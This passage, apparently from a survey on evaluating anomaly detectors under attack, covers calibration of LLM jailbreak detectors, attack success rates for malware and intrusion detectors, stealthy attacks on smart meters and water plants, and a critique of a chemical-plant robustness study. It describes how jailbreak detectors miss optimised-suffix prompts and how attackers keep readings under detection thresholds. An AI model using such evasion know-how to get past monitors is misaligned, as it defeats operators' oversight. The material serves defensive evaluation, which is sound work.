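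The calibration inputs must be separate from the test inputs, because a threshold fitted to the test inputs automatically meets its false-alarm budget on them. The calibration inputs should also resemble the inputs the detector will receive in use. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a mismatch on detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it would otherwise refuse.

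Four of Tehabsim and colleagues' detectors use signals from inside the language model. MTK, for example, compares a prompt's internal representations with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half benign and half malicious, and passes the resulting rankings to an isolation forest. The researchers set each threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, allowing a false-alarm rate of up to 5%. They then counted false alarms on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users.

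MTK's false-alarm rate on the real prompts was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could raise the rate to about 9%, which doesn't explain rates this high. Setting the threshold on other ToxicChat prompts brought the rate close to 5%. The table gives MTK's results as percentages. The last three columns average over twelve jailbreak families, and the detection rates use the ToxicChat threshold.

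| Language model | False alarms, Dolly threshold | False alarms, ToxicChat threshold | AUROC | Detected, 5% budget | Detected, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6 | 5.4 | 93.5 | 57.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3 | 11.6 | 3.2 | 96.2 | 74.2 | 17.4 |
| Mistral | 27.2 | 4.8 | 94.3 | 60.8 | 16.0 |
| Vicuna | 25.2 | 4.2 | 91.2 | 55.4 | 36.9 |

The Dolly threshold had also made MTK look much better at catching jailbreaks. On Llama-2, its average detection rate was 96.5% with that threshold and 57.0% with the ToxicChat one. This is probably partly because 300 of MTK's stored benign prompts come from Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues removed duplicates from the calibration set, but other Dolly prompts still scored low and pulled the threshold down. An equally small ToxicChat sample gave fewer false alarms, so the calibration set's small size wasn't the cause.

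At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% detection on any language model. The 36.9% for MTK on Vicuna is slightly inflated, because its actual false-alarm rate there was 2%. The measured false-alarm rates are rough, since 1% of 500 test prompts is only five false alarms.

Averages over jailbreak families can hide a near-total failure on one of them. The SAA family, for example, attaches an optimised suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 91.8% for SAA but caught only 0.2% of these prompts at the 5% false-alarm budget. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. Reporting detection rates at a few nearby thresholds would reveal such a sharp change.

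The attackers in this study submitted published jailbreaks without optimising them against the detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues put adaptive attacks outside the study's scope, so the detection rates are upper limits on what the detectors would achieve against an adaptive attacker.

### Attack success rates and what they count

The attack success rate helps an operator judge how worthwhile evasion is for an attacker, but only if the report gives its denominator. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 100 malicious programs, and an attack then hides 30 of those 60. The attack succeeded on 50% of the programs the detector had caught, or 30% of all the programs. In total, 70% of the programs now pass undetected, including the 40 that the detector missed from the start.

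Herzog and colleagues use the first of these definitions in their November 2026 study of the Android malware detector MalSets. They count only malware that the detector flagged before the attack, because malware it already missed doesn't show that the attack worked. Those earlier misses lower the detector's F1-score instead. This separates the effect of the attack from poor detection, but the attack success rate then can't be interpreted without the F1-score. One detector in the study, DeepDrebin+, had an attack success rate of 0% and an F1-score of only 13.1%.

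Alatawi instead calculates the success rate by dividing by all altered malicious records. One of the fifteen intrusion detectors, based on linear discriminant analysis, caught only 43% of unaltered attack records, so an attacker who changed nothing would have a success rate of 57% by this definition. The tester can avoid misunderstanding by also reporting the rate for unaltered inputs.

A test that runs for several months also has to state how it combines them. Suppose the detector flags two malicious apps in one month and the attacker hides both, then it flags 98 the next month and the attacker hides none. The average of the monthly rates is 50%, but the pooled rate is 2%. For part of their study Herzog and colleagues pool the counts:

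$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_m E_m}{\sum_m D_m}$$

Here $D_m$ is the number of malicious apps that the detector flags in month $m$ before the attacker alters them, and $E_m$ is how many of those the attacker then hides. This formula was chosen because some detectors flag only a handful of malicious apps a month, which makes monthly rates unstable.

### When a figure expires

Herzog and colleagues measure robustness every month because the detectors keep changing. Each month an analyst labels 400 apps, which for most detectors are the ones with the least certain predictions, and the detectors retrain on the new labels. The attacks then target that month's version. Over 30 months, this amounts to 30 measurements, each of a different frozen version.

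Retraining can change the result a great deal. The study's strongest attack, Pierazzi and colleagues' method of transplanting harmless code, succeeded 100% of the time against a detector called DRMD when the altered apps were kept out of its training data, but 26.0% of the time when they were included in the monthly retraining. A figure from last month's DRMD would therefore be of little use to its operator. The success rate against MalSets was 0% in both cases because none of the attacks could lower its score by adding material, and this property of its design survives retraining.

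New stored examples can also make a figure obsolete. Tehabsim and colleagues drew new sets of stored prompts for MTK while keeping its test prompts and isolation forest fixed. On Mistral, detection of SAA prompts ranged from 0% to 100% across these sets. In another experiment, they replaced 200 stored malicious prompts with SAA-like ones, refitted the forest and reset the threshold. Average detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

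### Smallest evading changes and curves over the budget

The smallest evading change is the size of the smallest permitted change that lets an anomaly pass, as in the four-sensor example. An engineer can use it to compare the detector's safety margin with a physical quantity, such as the accuracy of a sensor. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for this change but may miss it, so the value they find is an upper limit on the true size.

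In the eight-score example, the anomalies' scores must drop by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points to evade the detector, so the median drop is 2.5 points. The median is usually safer to report than the mean, which is not finite if even one anomaly cannot evade the detector. An attacker who can choose which anomaly to submit will choose the one that needs only a 1-point drop, and neither the median nor the mean shows that minimum.

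These four values also give the detection rate at every budget. For example, a budget of 2 is enough to hide the two anomalies that need a change of 2 or less. The table shows the resulting curve alongside the AUROC.

| Budget | Detection rate | AUROC, anomalies attacked | AUROC, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 96.9% | 71.9% |
| 3 | 25% | 87.5% | 28.1% |
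| 4 | 0% | 71.9% | 3.1% |

At a budget of 1, the detector has lost a quarter of its detections, but its AUROC is still perfect. At a budget of 4, it detects no anomalies, yet its AUROC is 71.9% when only anomalies are attacked.

A curve helps when nobody knows exactly how much the attacker can change. It also prevents a tester from choosing the one budget at which a favoured detector does best. But every point has to come from the same frozen detector. Nafez and colleagues report a robust AUROC for PatchGuard on MVTec AD of 80.3% at 2/255, 74.2% at 4/255 and 71.1% at 8/255, but they trained a new version for each budget. The clean AUROC also falls, from 90.1% to 88.1%. These results show what the training method can achieve at each budget, but an owner of one version can't use them to predict how it would do at the other two.

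Separate curves for hidden anomalies and false alarms are more informative than one curve for both. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) gives such curves for AUROC and for AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and depends on how common anomalies are. On the paper's test set of 4,000 normal inputs and 1,000 anomalies, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and has a 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 82%. If only one input in 1,000 were anomalous, its precision would be 1.8%.

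### How much harm an undetected attacker can do

An attacker who knows the detector and controls the readings it receives can stay below any threshold the operator chooses. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues point out in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016) that the detection rate is then 0% by definition. A curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate would be flat and couldn't distinguish a good detector from a bad one. Detectors still differ in how much harm such an attacker can do, so researchers in this field plot that harm against the frequency of false alarms.

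Mashima and Cárdenas (2012), in *Evaluating Electricity Theft Detectors in Smart Grid Networks*, applied this idea to customers who tamper with their meters to lower their bills. Their method has three steps:

1. Set each detector's threshold so that its false-alarm rate is as close as possible to a chosen limit without exceeding it.
2. Find the false readings that save the thief the most money without raising an alarm.
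3. Prefer the detector that allows the smallest loss.

The data were six months of readings from 108 customers, taken every 15 minutes. Each detector was trained on four weeks of a customer's readings and tested on the following day. The simplest detector raises an alarm if the day's average consumption is too low, so a thief who knows the threshold can report exactly that amount all day. ARMA-GLR forecasts each reading from earlier ones and raises an alarm if the readings are too far below the forecasts on average. The table compares the detectors at false-alarm rates near 5%.

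| Detector | False-alarm rate | Revenue lost to an undetected thief |
|---|---|---|
| ARMA-GLR | 4.2% | 38% |
| Daily average | 5.0% | 43% |
| CUSUM (adds up shortfalls) | 4.9% | 62% |
| EWMA (recent readings count more) | 4.7% | 68% |
| Local outlier factor | 5.2% | 77% |

A utility can weigh these losses against the cost of investigating false alarms, which it couldn't do with an AUROC. But the figures depend on finding the best attack, and a thief with a better one could steal more. Mashima and Cárdenas could not prove that their attack on the local outlier factor was optimal, but that detector already performed worst, so a better attack would not change its ranking.

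They also show why old attacks are a poor test of a new defence. Their attack on ARMA-GLR keeps every reading the same amount below its forecast. Adding a check for similar consecutive errors let the detector catch all of these attacks. The thief could respond by alternating between readings that match the forecast and readings twice as far below it as before. This evaded the check and let the thief steal almost as much electricity. Anyone who tested the check only on the original attacks would have seen a 100% detection rate and could have concluded that the problem was solved.

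Urbina and colleagues measured physical damage in a water treatment testbed. Their detectors predict each sensor reading and look at the error $r_k$, the distance between prediction and reading. A stateless test raises an alarm when a single error exceeds the threshold. The stateful CUSUM test keeps a running total,

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\ S_k + r_k - \delta)$$

where $\delta$ here is a small allowance for normal errors, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the threshold.

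Suppose both thresholds are 5 and $\delta$ is 1. Under the stateless test, every false reading can differ from the prediction by 5. Under CUSUM, one false reading can differ by 6, which brings the running total to 5, but each one after that can differ by only 1. If every prediction starts from the last false reading, these errors add up over ten readings to 50 under the stateless test and 15 under CUSUM. A fair comparison would set the two thresholds to give equally frequent false alarms.

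In the testbed, the attacker under-reported the level of a tank so that the controller would leave the inlet valve open too long. The tank overflowed if the true level got 0.3 metres above the reported one. The stateless test prevented an overflow only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented it with about 170 minutes between false alarms. That estimate is rough because the eight-hour run without attacks would have contained only about three false alarms.

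Urbina and colleagues report the expected time between false alarms because a percentage can mislead. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about 86 false alarms a day for a detector that decides every second, and one every six weeks for a detector that decides every hour.

They also attacked the control of the water's acidity. A simple linear model with a stateful test had detected 100% of the attacks they first tried. Even against a more elaborate linear model, an attacker who adapted to the detector brought the pH below 5, low enough to damage the plant's filters, in under three minutes. With their best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes, which didn't prevent the damage but would have given operators more time to notice.

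Harm curves can also guide the choice of threshold. In *Evaluating the Security of Anomaly Detection in CPS*, Cárdenas and Daescu describe a simulated chemical reactor in which a threshold below 1.8 stopped undetected attacks from raising the pressure to 3,000 kPa. An operator can start from the pressure the tank can bear, find the highest threshold that protects it, and then decide whether the false alarms are tolerable. This only works if the harm is measurable, and there may be no sensible common unit of harm for a detector that screens for many kinds of intrusion.

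### Combining several figures into one

Reporting several figures makes it harder to rank detectors, so some researchers combine them. Alatawi's Robustness Index is

$$\text{RI} = \frac{BA_R + F1_R - \text{ASR} + 1}{3}$$

$BA_R$ is balanced accuracy, the average share of each class that the detector labels correctly. $F1_R$ is the average F1-score across the classes. Both include altered records. ASR is the attack success rate. The index runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

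Detectors with the same index can differ widely in how often attacks evade them. A detector with 0.90 for both accuracy measures and an attack success rate of 0.40 scores 0.80. A detector with 0.75 for both measures and a success rate of 0.10 also scores 0.80, although it lets through only a quarter as many altered attacks. The equal weights imply that a one-point gain in balanced accuracy is worth as much as a one-point drop in attack success, which few operators would have reason to believe.

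In Alatawi's results, the index averaged 0.68 for single detectors and 0.74 for ensembles without adversarial training. The attack success rate was about 0.56 for both groups, so the ensembles scored higher because they classified better overall, not because they resisted evasion better.

The mix of records in the test set also affects the index. Alatawi's test data contain about 1,037,000 normal records, 231,000 unaltered attacks and 205,000 altered ones. A useless detector that flagged every record would have a balanced accuracy of 0.50, an average F1-score of 0.23 and an attack success rate of 0. Its index would be 0.58, only 0.10 below the average for the single detectors. Alatawi recommends reporting the index together with its components, which would make such a detector easy to identify.

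## One measurement in full: detectors for a simulated chemical plant

Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, tested two neural networks that monitor a simulated chemical plant. They state that their method measures the robustness of already-trained detectors and is not a way to train robust ones. They concluded that one network was about twice as robust as the other, but the attack counts in the same paper show that the attack succeeded more often against the network they rated more robust.

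The paper mentions adversarial training only as something an owner might do after seeing the result. Three years later, the same group wrote in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks Using Deep Learning* (Perales Gomez, Fernandez Maimo and colleagues, 2025) that the effectiveness of adversarial training in industrial anomaly detection still needed proof.

### An attack that undoes itself

The method addresses a flaw in ordinary tests, which would count an alteration as a successful evasion even if it undoes the attack. The paper gives the example of a water network in which a valve's position runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). An attacker closes the valves to cut off a district, then alters the data to avoid detection. If the alteration moves the valves back to 1, the data look normal, but the district has its water again.

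Suppose the detector passes any position above 0.3, and the district needs at least 0.6. Changing the position from 0 to 0.4 hides a real shortage, but changing it to 0.8 ends the shortage. Both changes get past the detector, but counting the larger one raises the average change size and makes the detector look harder to evade than it is.

The example assumes that the altered number controls the valve. If an attacker only falsifies the valve's reported position, a sample that looks perfectly normal is the ideal evasion. Perales Gómez and colleagues describe malicious samples that reach a device and affect it. That description fits commands sent to a valve better than it fits their own data, which are mostly measurements.

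### The four steps

1. Prepare the models. Besides the detector, the tester trains several support models on the same data, which will later judge whether an altered sample is still anomalous. They should generalise well, differ in design from the detector and give nearly the same results after each training run. They can be slow, because they never run in the plant.
2. Generate the attacks. The tester takes anomalies from the test data and alters them until the detector labels them normal. An attack without this target might only turn one fault into another, which would still raise the alarm.
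3. Discard the harmless samples. If most of the support models call an altered sample normal, the tester assumes that it has become normal and drops it.
4. Compute the empirical robustness from the samples that remain.

Training the support models leaves the detector unchanged, so the detector stays frozen throughout. Let $x_i$ be an anomaly, $x_i'$ its altered version, and $S$ the set of anomalies whose altered versions passed the detector and were not discarded. Empirical robustness is

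$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\|x_i' - x_i\|}{\|x_i\|}$$

If an anomaly has length 10 and the attack changes it by 6, its ratio is 0.6. A higher average ratio means that successful attacks needed larger changes, which counts as greater robustness under this method.

The new part is the filter in step 3. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library for testing models, already defined the measure the same way, as an average over successful attacks only, and uses the L2 norm by default.

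### The plant, the detectors and the attack

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulation of a chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. The data come from *Additional Tennessee Eastman Process Simulation Data for Anomaly Detection Evaluation*, by Rieth, Amsel and colleagues. They simulated 20 faults, with 500 training runs and 500 test runs for each, and recorded the plant every three minutes. Each test run lasts 48 hours, and the fault begins after eight hours.

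Each record has 52 features: 41 measurements and 11 variables that the plant's operators or controllers can set. Perales Gómez and colleagues joined five consecutive records into one sample of 260 numbers and standardised the data using the training set's mean and standard deviation. They left out faults 3, 9 and 15 because these barely change the readings. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) excludes the same three because they cause no observable change in mean or variance.

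One detector is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the five records in order and carries information from each to the next. The other is a 1D-CNN (one-dimensional convolutional network), which slides small filters along the sequence. The support models are a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

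The attacker has full access to both detectors and can change every feature. If $J$ is the detector's loss for the label "normal", each step of the attack is

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - 0.005 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x J(x_n, \text{normal})\right)$$

(The paper prints a plus sign, which would push samples away from the normal label if $J$ is an ordinary loss. This is probably a misprint, since the attack worked millions of times.) The attack stops changing a sample as soon as the detector classifies it as normal, which avoids the unnecessarily large changes that a fixed number of steps would make. If the detector never does, the attack stops after 100 steps.

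Perales Gómez and colleagues set no perturbation budget, but the step limit still limits the perturbation. A hundred steps of 0.005 can move each number by at most 0.5 standard deviations, so the L2 length of the whole change is at most 0.5 × √260 ≈ 8.06.

### The reported result

| | 1D-CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| F1-score without an attack | 0.976 | 0.929 |
| Median empirical robustness | 1.110 | 0.601 |
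| Median CLEVER score | 0.046 | 0.023 |

The 1D-CNN does better on every line, and Perales Gómez and colleagues recommend it. They suggest that its greater robustness may come from its size (12,597 trainable parameters against 2,453) and from dropout, a training technique they used only for the 1D-CNN. Because they tested only one copy of each network, they can't separate these explanations from each other or from chance differences between training runs.

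They also report that without the filter, both detectors would have appeared about twice as robust. An increase makes sense, because an attack that turns a fault into normal operation probably needs a large change. The size of the increase is harder to explain, because the filter removed only 10% of the LSTM's evasions. Even if these had the largest ratios, the median of the rest would be the 45th percentile of the original list. Halving the median would require the 50th percentile to be twice the 45th, which would be unusual. A mean can halve much more easily, because a few huge ratios can dominate it. The paper's formula defines a mean but its main results are medians, so the doubling may come partly from comparing a mean with a median.

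### Counting the attacks that failed

Empirical robustness leaves out every anomaly that the attack failed to hide. The success rates in this table are calculated from the paper's counts, which the paper does not use to rank the detectors.

| | 1D-CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies attacked | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Passed by the detector as normal | 3,007,479 (75%) | 2,652,192 (66%) |
| Discarded by the support models | 462,023 | 270,110 |
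| Remaining evasions | 2,545,456 (64%) | 2,382,082 (60%) |

The attack evaded the 1D-CNN more often, before and after filtering. A small example shows how a detector can be evaded more often and still get the better robustness score. Each row gives the relative change needed to hide one of five anomalies, and a dash means the attack failed.

| Anomaly | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
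| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | – | 1.5 |
| 4 | – | 1.5 |
| 5 | – | 1.5 |
| Median over successes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 100% |

Detector A is at least as hard to evade as detector B on every anomaly, yet B appears three times as robust. Defeating the difficult attacks lowers A's score, because its median then includes only the easy ones.

The order of the real detectors doesn't depend much on the choice of denominator. The paper gives the test set as 4,250,000 samples, which is 17 faults × 500 runs × 500 samples, but says the attack started from 4,000,000 anomalies. Dividing by 4,250,000 gives 60% for the 1D-CNN and 56% for the LSTM after filtering. Dividing instead by 4,000,000 minus the discarded samples gives 72% and 64%.

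Some of these anomalies may have passed as normal before the attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) excludes such inputs from the success rate, as Herzog and colleagues do. Excluding them here could reverse the filtered order only if the 1D-CNN had missed about 400,000 anomalies, or 10%, which is very unlikely given its F1-score of 0.976.

These results don't establish that the LSTM is the more robust design. The gap after filtering is only four percentage points, and it comes from one trained copy of each network. The millions of samples come from only 500 simulated runs per fault, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples would.

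The 1D-CNN could also fail more often while needing larger changes when it does fail. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a separate measure for each property. Adversarial frequency is how often a model fails within a limit on the size of the change, and adversarial severity depends on how small a change is enough to make it fail. The medians of 1.110 and 0.601 are about severity, and an operator also needs to know the frequency.

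Carlini and colleagues offer two consistent ways to report such a test. If the size of the change is unlimited, the attack should always succeed, and the tester reports how large the changes were. If the size is limited, the tester counts every anomaly that needs a larger change as a failed attack. Perales Gómez and colleagues stopped their attack after 100 steps, so it often failed, but they reported the sizes of the changes as if it had always succeeded.

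### Does the CLEVER score settle the matter?

CLEVER uses the slopes around an input to estimate a safe distance, so it does not depend on whether an attack succeeded. Its medians over 5,000 random samples also favour the 1D-CNN by a factor of two, which is some evidence for the paper's ranking.

The evidence is weak, however, because Weng and colleagues designed CLEVER to estimate a lower bound on the change an attacker needs. If one detector withstands every change up to at least 0.046 and another withstands every change up to at least 0.023, an attacker may still need a larger change to fool the second. Both median scores are also much smaller than the attack's changes. A single step that changes all 260 numbers by 0.005 already has an L2 length of 0.081. CLEVER scores therefore don't show which detector does better against changes as large as the attack's.

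### What the support models can judge

The filter's reliability depends on the support models, which made more mistakes than the detectors they were used to evaluate. On unaltered test data, the random forest had an F1-score of 0.844 and XGBoost had 0.781. The detectors scored 0.976 and 0.929, but the comparison is rough because the detectors also had to name the fault. Perales Gómez and colleagues expected the support models to perform worse and considered this acceptable as long as they captured the core of the normal data. They acknowledge that a different choice of support models could change the robustness figure, and call this the method's most critical limitation.

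With only two support models, a majority means both, so the tester discards a sample if both models classify it as normal and otherwise keeps it. One sentence in the paper describes the opposite rule, but the rest of the paper is consistent with this one. The filter can mistakenly keep a harmless sample if either model raises a false alarm, or discard a harmful one if both models miss it.

The second error is particularly worrying in a security test. An attack that evades the detector, the random forest and XGBoost may have restored normal operation, or it may be a very good attack, and the filter treats both as harmless. Perales Gómez and colleagues recognise that an attack on one model can also work on others, and try to reduce this risk by choosing support models that differ from the detector. But Meskini and colleagues' surrogate attack harmed tree models most, even though they computed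 it on a neural network, so choosing different designs may not help much.

If every discarded sample was still harmful, the success rates would be 75% for the 1D-CNN and 66% for the LSTM. If the filter correctly discarded the 1D-CNN's samples but wrongly discarded the LSTM's, the rates would be 64% and 66%, and the order would reverse.

A tester could roughly estimate the filter's errors by running it on unaltered data. Both support models will classify some of the original anomalies as normal. If they misclassify 8% this way, then discarding 10% of the LSTM's evasions is hardly evidence that the attack made those samples harmless. Running the filter on normal samples would show how often it keeps harmless ones. Neither check would measure the filter's errors on samples altered by an attack, which may be harder to classify.

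### What a change of 111% means

Perales Gómez and colleagues interpret the median of 1.110 as a change of about 111% of the original sample. The percentage is large because of the formula's denominator, even though the attack could not move any number by more than half a standard deviation.

In standardised data, zero is a sensor's average, so the length of a sample measures how far the plant is from its average state. Suppose a temperature sensor has an average of 120 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. Lowering a reading of 122 °C by 1 °C changes its standardised value from 1 to 0.5, a change of 50%. Lowering a reading of 130 °C by the same amount changes its standardised value from 5 to 4.5, a change of only 10%. In both cases, the attacker changed the actual temperature reading by less than 1%.

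If the paper uses the L2 norm, the step limit shows roughly how much this matters. Since no change can be longer than 8.06, a ratio of 1.110 or more requires an original sample with a length of at most 7.26. The root-mean-square length of a sample in the standardised training data is √260, or about 16.1. At least half of the 1D-CNN's remaining evasions therefore started from anomalies unusually close to the average state. Severe faults probably increased the standard deviations, which left the milder faults with small standardised values.

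The ranking could therefore depend on which anomalies the attack hid, because each median covers a different set. A set with more mild faults gets a higher score even if the attacker changes the readings by the same amount. A fairer comparison would use the same anomalies for both detectors and give the changes in standard deviations, or in degrees and bars where an engineer has to judge them.

### Fault classifiers and other detectors

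Both networks learned from labelled examples of all 17 faults, and the attack used new runs of the same faults. The networks are classifiers with 18 labels, one for normal operation and one for each fault, so an attack evades detection by making "normal" the most likely label. A plant without labelled faults can't build such a detector, and these results may not apply to a detector trained only on normal data.

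Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, used the same simulated plant to test 27 detectors that need no labelled faults. The detectors' F1-scores ranged from 0.907 to 0.970 without any attack. But an untrained LSTM autoencoder came 11th, with 0.933, so a high score on these data is easy to achieve. Repeating the robustness test on some of these detectors would be more useful to most plants than comparing two classifiers.

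Another limit is that the data are simulated. Hartung and colleagues expect real chemical data to be considerably harder, and *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) argues that simulators fail to capture the noise and irregular faults of real plants. The simulated faults, such as a change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water or the loss of a feed, are also not cyberattacks, although Perales Gómez and colleagues describe them that way. A saboteur could cause similar disturbances, but would probably choose those that do the most damage or are easiest to hide.

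### Repairing the measurement

Most of the problems can be fixed without retraining either detector. The simplest fix is to report the number of failed attacks. *VAASI* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2023) already reports the number of evasions alongside the average change, though it again relies on a random forest to judge whether a sample is still anomalous.

The median should also include the failures, counted as changes larger than the limit. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) follows a similar rule and leaves out the curve for the median change if fewer than half of the attacks succeed. With 4,000,000 anomalies, the corrected median is roughly the 2,000,000th smallest change, which is the 79th percentile of the 1D-CNN's remaining evasions and the 84th of the LSTM's. The 1D-CNN might still have the higher median, but the published figures are not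 enough to tell.

A fixed budget would make the comparison clearer. Because the attack stops at the first success, the tester can draw a curve of success rate against budget just by saving the size of each change and sorting the results. At 0.5 standard deviations, the unfiltered curves reach 75% for the 1D-CNN and 66% for the LSTM. They may cross at a smaller budget, in which case the better detector depends on how much the attacker can change. To check each point, the tester should also run PGD with that budget, since an attack that stops early may miss a better direction.

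Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, did use fixed budgets on a larger set of data from the same simulated plant, with 28 faults. They tested three classifiers: a simple feed-forward network (MLP), a recurrent network (GRU) and a convolutional network (TCN). These are their accuracies at an L-infinity budget of 0.30 standard deviations:

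| Network | No attack | Random noise | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| GRU | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| TCN | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The ranking depends on the attack. The TCN does better than the GRU under PGD but worse under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Testing with PGD alone would also have made the MLP look much more robust than it is. An attacker can choose the most effective attack for each network, so the fairest single figure from this table for each network is its lowest. The lowest figures are 0.24, 0.14 and 0.19.

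Random noise lowered accuracy surprisingly far at this budget. For the MLP, PGD lowered it by only four points more than noise did. At a budget of 0.015, noise had almost no effect, while PGD lowered accuracy to between 0.53 and 0.55 for all three networks. Perales Gómez and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.5 standard deviations and reported no test with noise, so some of their evasions may not have needed a carefully chosen direction. The accuracies that Pozdnyakov and colleagues reported can't show how many faults passed as normal, because accuracy also falls when a network confuses two faults or raises a false alarm.

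Checking whether the altered samples are still harmful is the hardest part, but here the tester can check by running the plant simulation. The tester first has to define harm, for example as a reactor pressure above the safe limit or a product that fails its specification. If the attacker sends commands, the attack may change only the 11 variables that control the plant. The simulator then produces the 41 resulting measurements, and the detector scores the result. If the attacker falsifies measurements, the fault continues while the detector receives the false values. If the controllers also receive them, the simulation has to include the controllers' reaction.

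Running the plant would also expose a timing problem. A detector that makes a decision every three minutes would use overlapping samples, so the same record would appear in up to five of them. An attack that alters each sample separately can give that record up to five different values, but a real attacker can send only one.

Simulating millions of attacks may take too long, but a few hundred for each fault, drawn from both the discarded and the remaining evasions, would be enough for a useful estimate. If most of the discarded ones still cause harm, the success rates of 75% and 66% are closer to the truth than 64% and 60%, and the support models have excluded some of the best attacks.

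## Proving robustness instead of testing it

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A proof can rule this out for a given input by showing that no change within the budget alters the detector's decision. Researchers call such a proof a certificate.

Suppose an attacker wants to make a normal input cause a false alarm by raising its anomaly score. An attack gives a lower bound on the highest score the attacker could reach, and a proof gives an upper bound. If the alarm threshold lies between these bounds, we don't yet know whether the input is safe.

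Suppose the earlier autoencoder, which reconstructs two numbers as their average, has a threshold of 0.1, and the L-infinity budget is also 0.1. The normal input (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.005. The best attack moves it to (0.7, 0.4), which scores 0.045.

The simplest proof uses ranges. The first number stays between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.4 and 0.6, and their average between 0.45 and 0.65. Neither number can differ from the average by more than 0.25, so the score is at most 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. This bound is above the threshold, so it doesn't rule out a false alarm. The bound is too high because it combines values that can't occur together. If the first number is 0.7, the average can't be 0.45.

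Cutting both ranges in half gives four smaller cases. In the worst one, the first number is between 0.6 and 0.7 and the second is between 0.4 and 0.5. Their average is then between 0.5 and 0.6, so neither number can differ from it by more than 0.2. The score is therefore at most 0.08 in every case, and no allowed change can cause a false alarm.

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to AUROC in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. They use proven bounds on the scores to calculate the guaranteed AUC, a lower limit on the worst-case AUROC.

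### Verifying the DEAN ensemble

Böing, Klüttermann and Müller (2022), in *Post-Robustifying Deep Anomaly Detection Ensembles by Model Selection*, verified a detector called DEAN, an ensemble of small neural networks. Each network $f_i$ receives only some of the features and learns to output 1 on normal data. The networks have no constant terms, so they can't simply ignore their inputs and always output 1. If $q_i$ is a network's average output on the training data, the anomaly score is

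$$A(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(f_i(x) - q_i\right)^2}$$

The goal is to find the largest anomaly score that any input within an L-infinity distance $\epsilon$ of a normal input can have. If it is below the threshold, the attacker can't turn that input into a false alarm. Searching the whole ensemble at once would be too slow, so Böing and colleagues split the problem:

1. For each network, they ask a solver whether any allowed input makes the error $|f_i(x) - q_i|$ larger than some value. The solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold.
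2. They repeat the question with higher or lower values until they have the network's largest error $w_i$ to the desired precision. The solver also returns an input that causes an error of about that size.
3. They combine the largest errors into an upper bound on the ensemble's score, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i w_i^2}$.
4. They build one input from those the solver returned. These usually change every feature by the full $\epsilon$, so for each feature, the networks that use it vote on whether to raise or lower it. The ensemble's score on the resulting input is a lower bound on the largest score.

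Suppose three networks have largest errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The upper bound on the score is √(0.09/3) ≈ 0.173. If the first two reach their largest errors when a shared feature rises and the third when it falls, the vote raises the feature. The third network's error might then be only 0.1, which gives a score of √(0.06/3) ≈ 0.141. The true maximum is between 0.141 and 0.173, so we can't tell whether it exceeds a threshold of 0.16.

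In practice the bounds were much closer. Böing and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with 32 features each on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On 20 samples, the gap between the bounds was always less than 2%. The gap could be larger on other data, but a tester can always measure it by computing both bounds.

DEAN was also compared with RandNet, an ensemble of autoencoders, and DeepSVDD, a single larger network, on eight datasets with 10 to 561 features. Verification time rose steeply with the number of features for RandNet and less steeply for DeepSVDD. On the 561-feature dataset, the solver timed out on RandNet's autoencoders. DEAN's verification time stayed constant because each of its networks receives the same number of features regardless of how many the dataset has. DEAN was slower than the others on some of the smaller datasets, but its networks can be verified in parallel.

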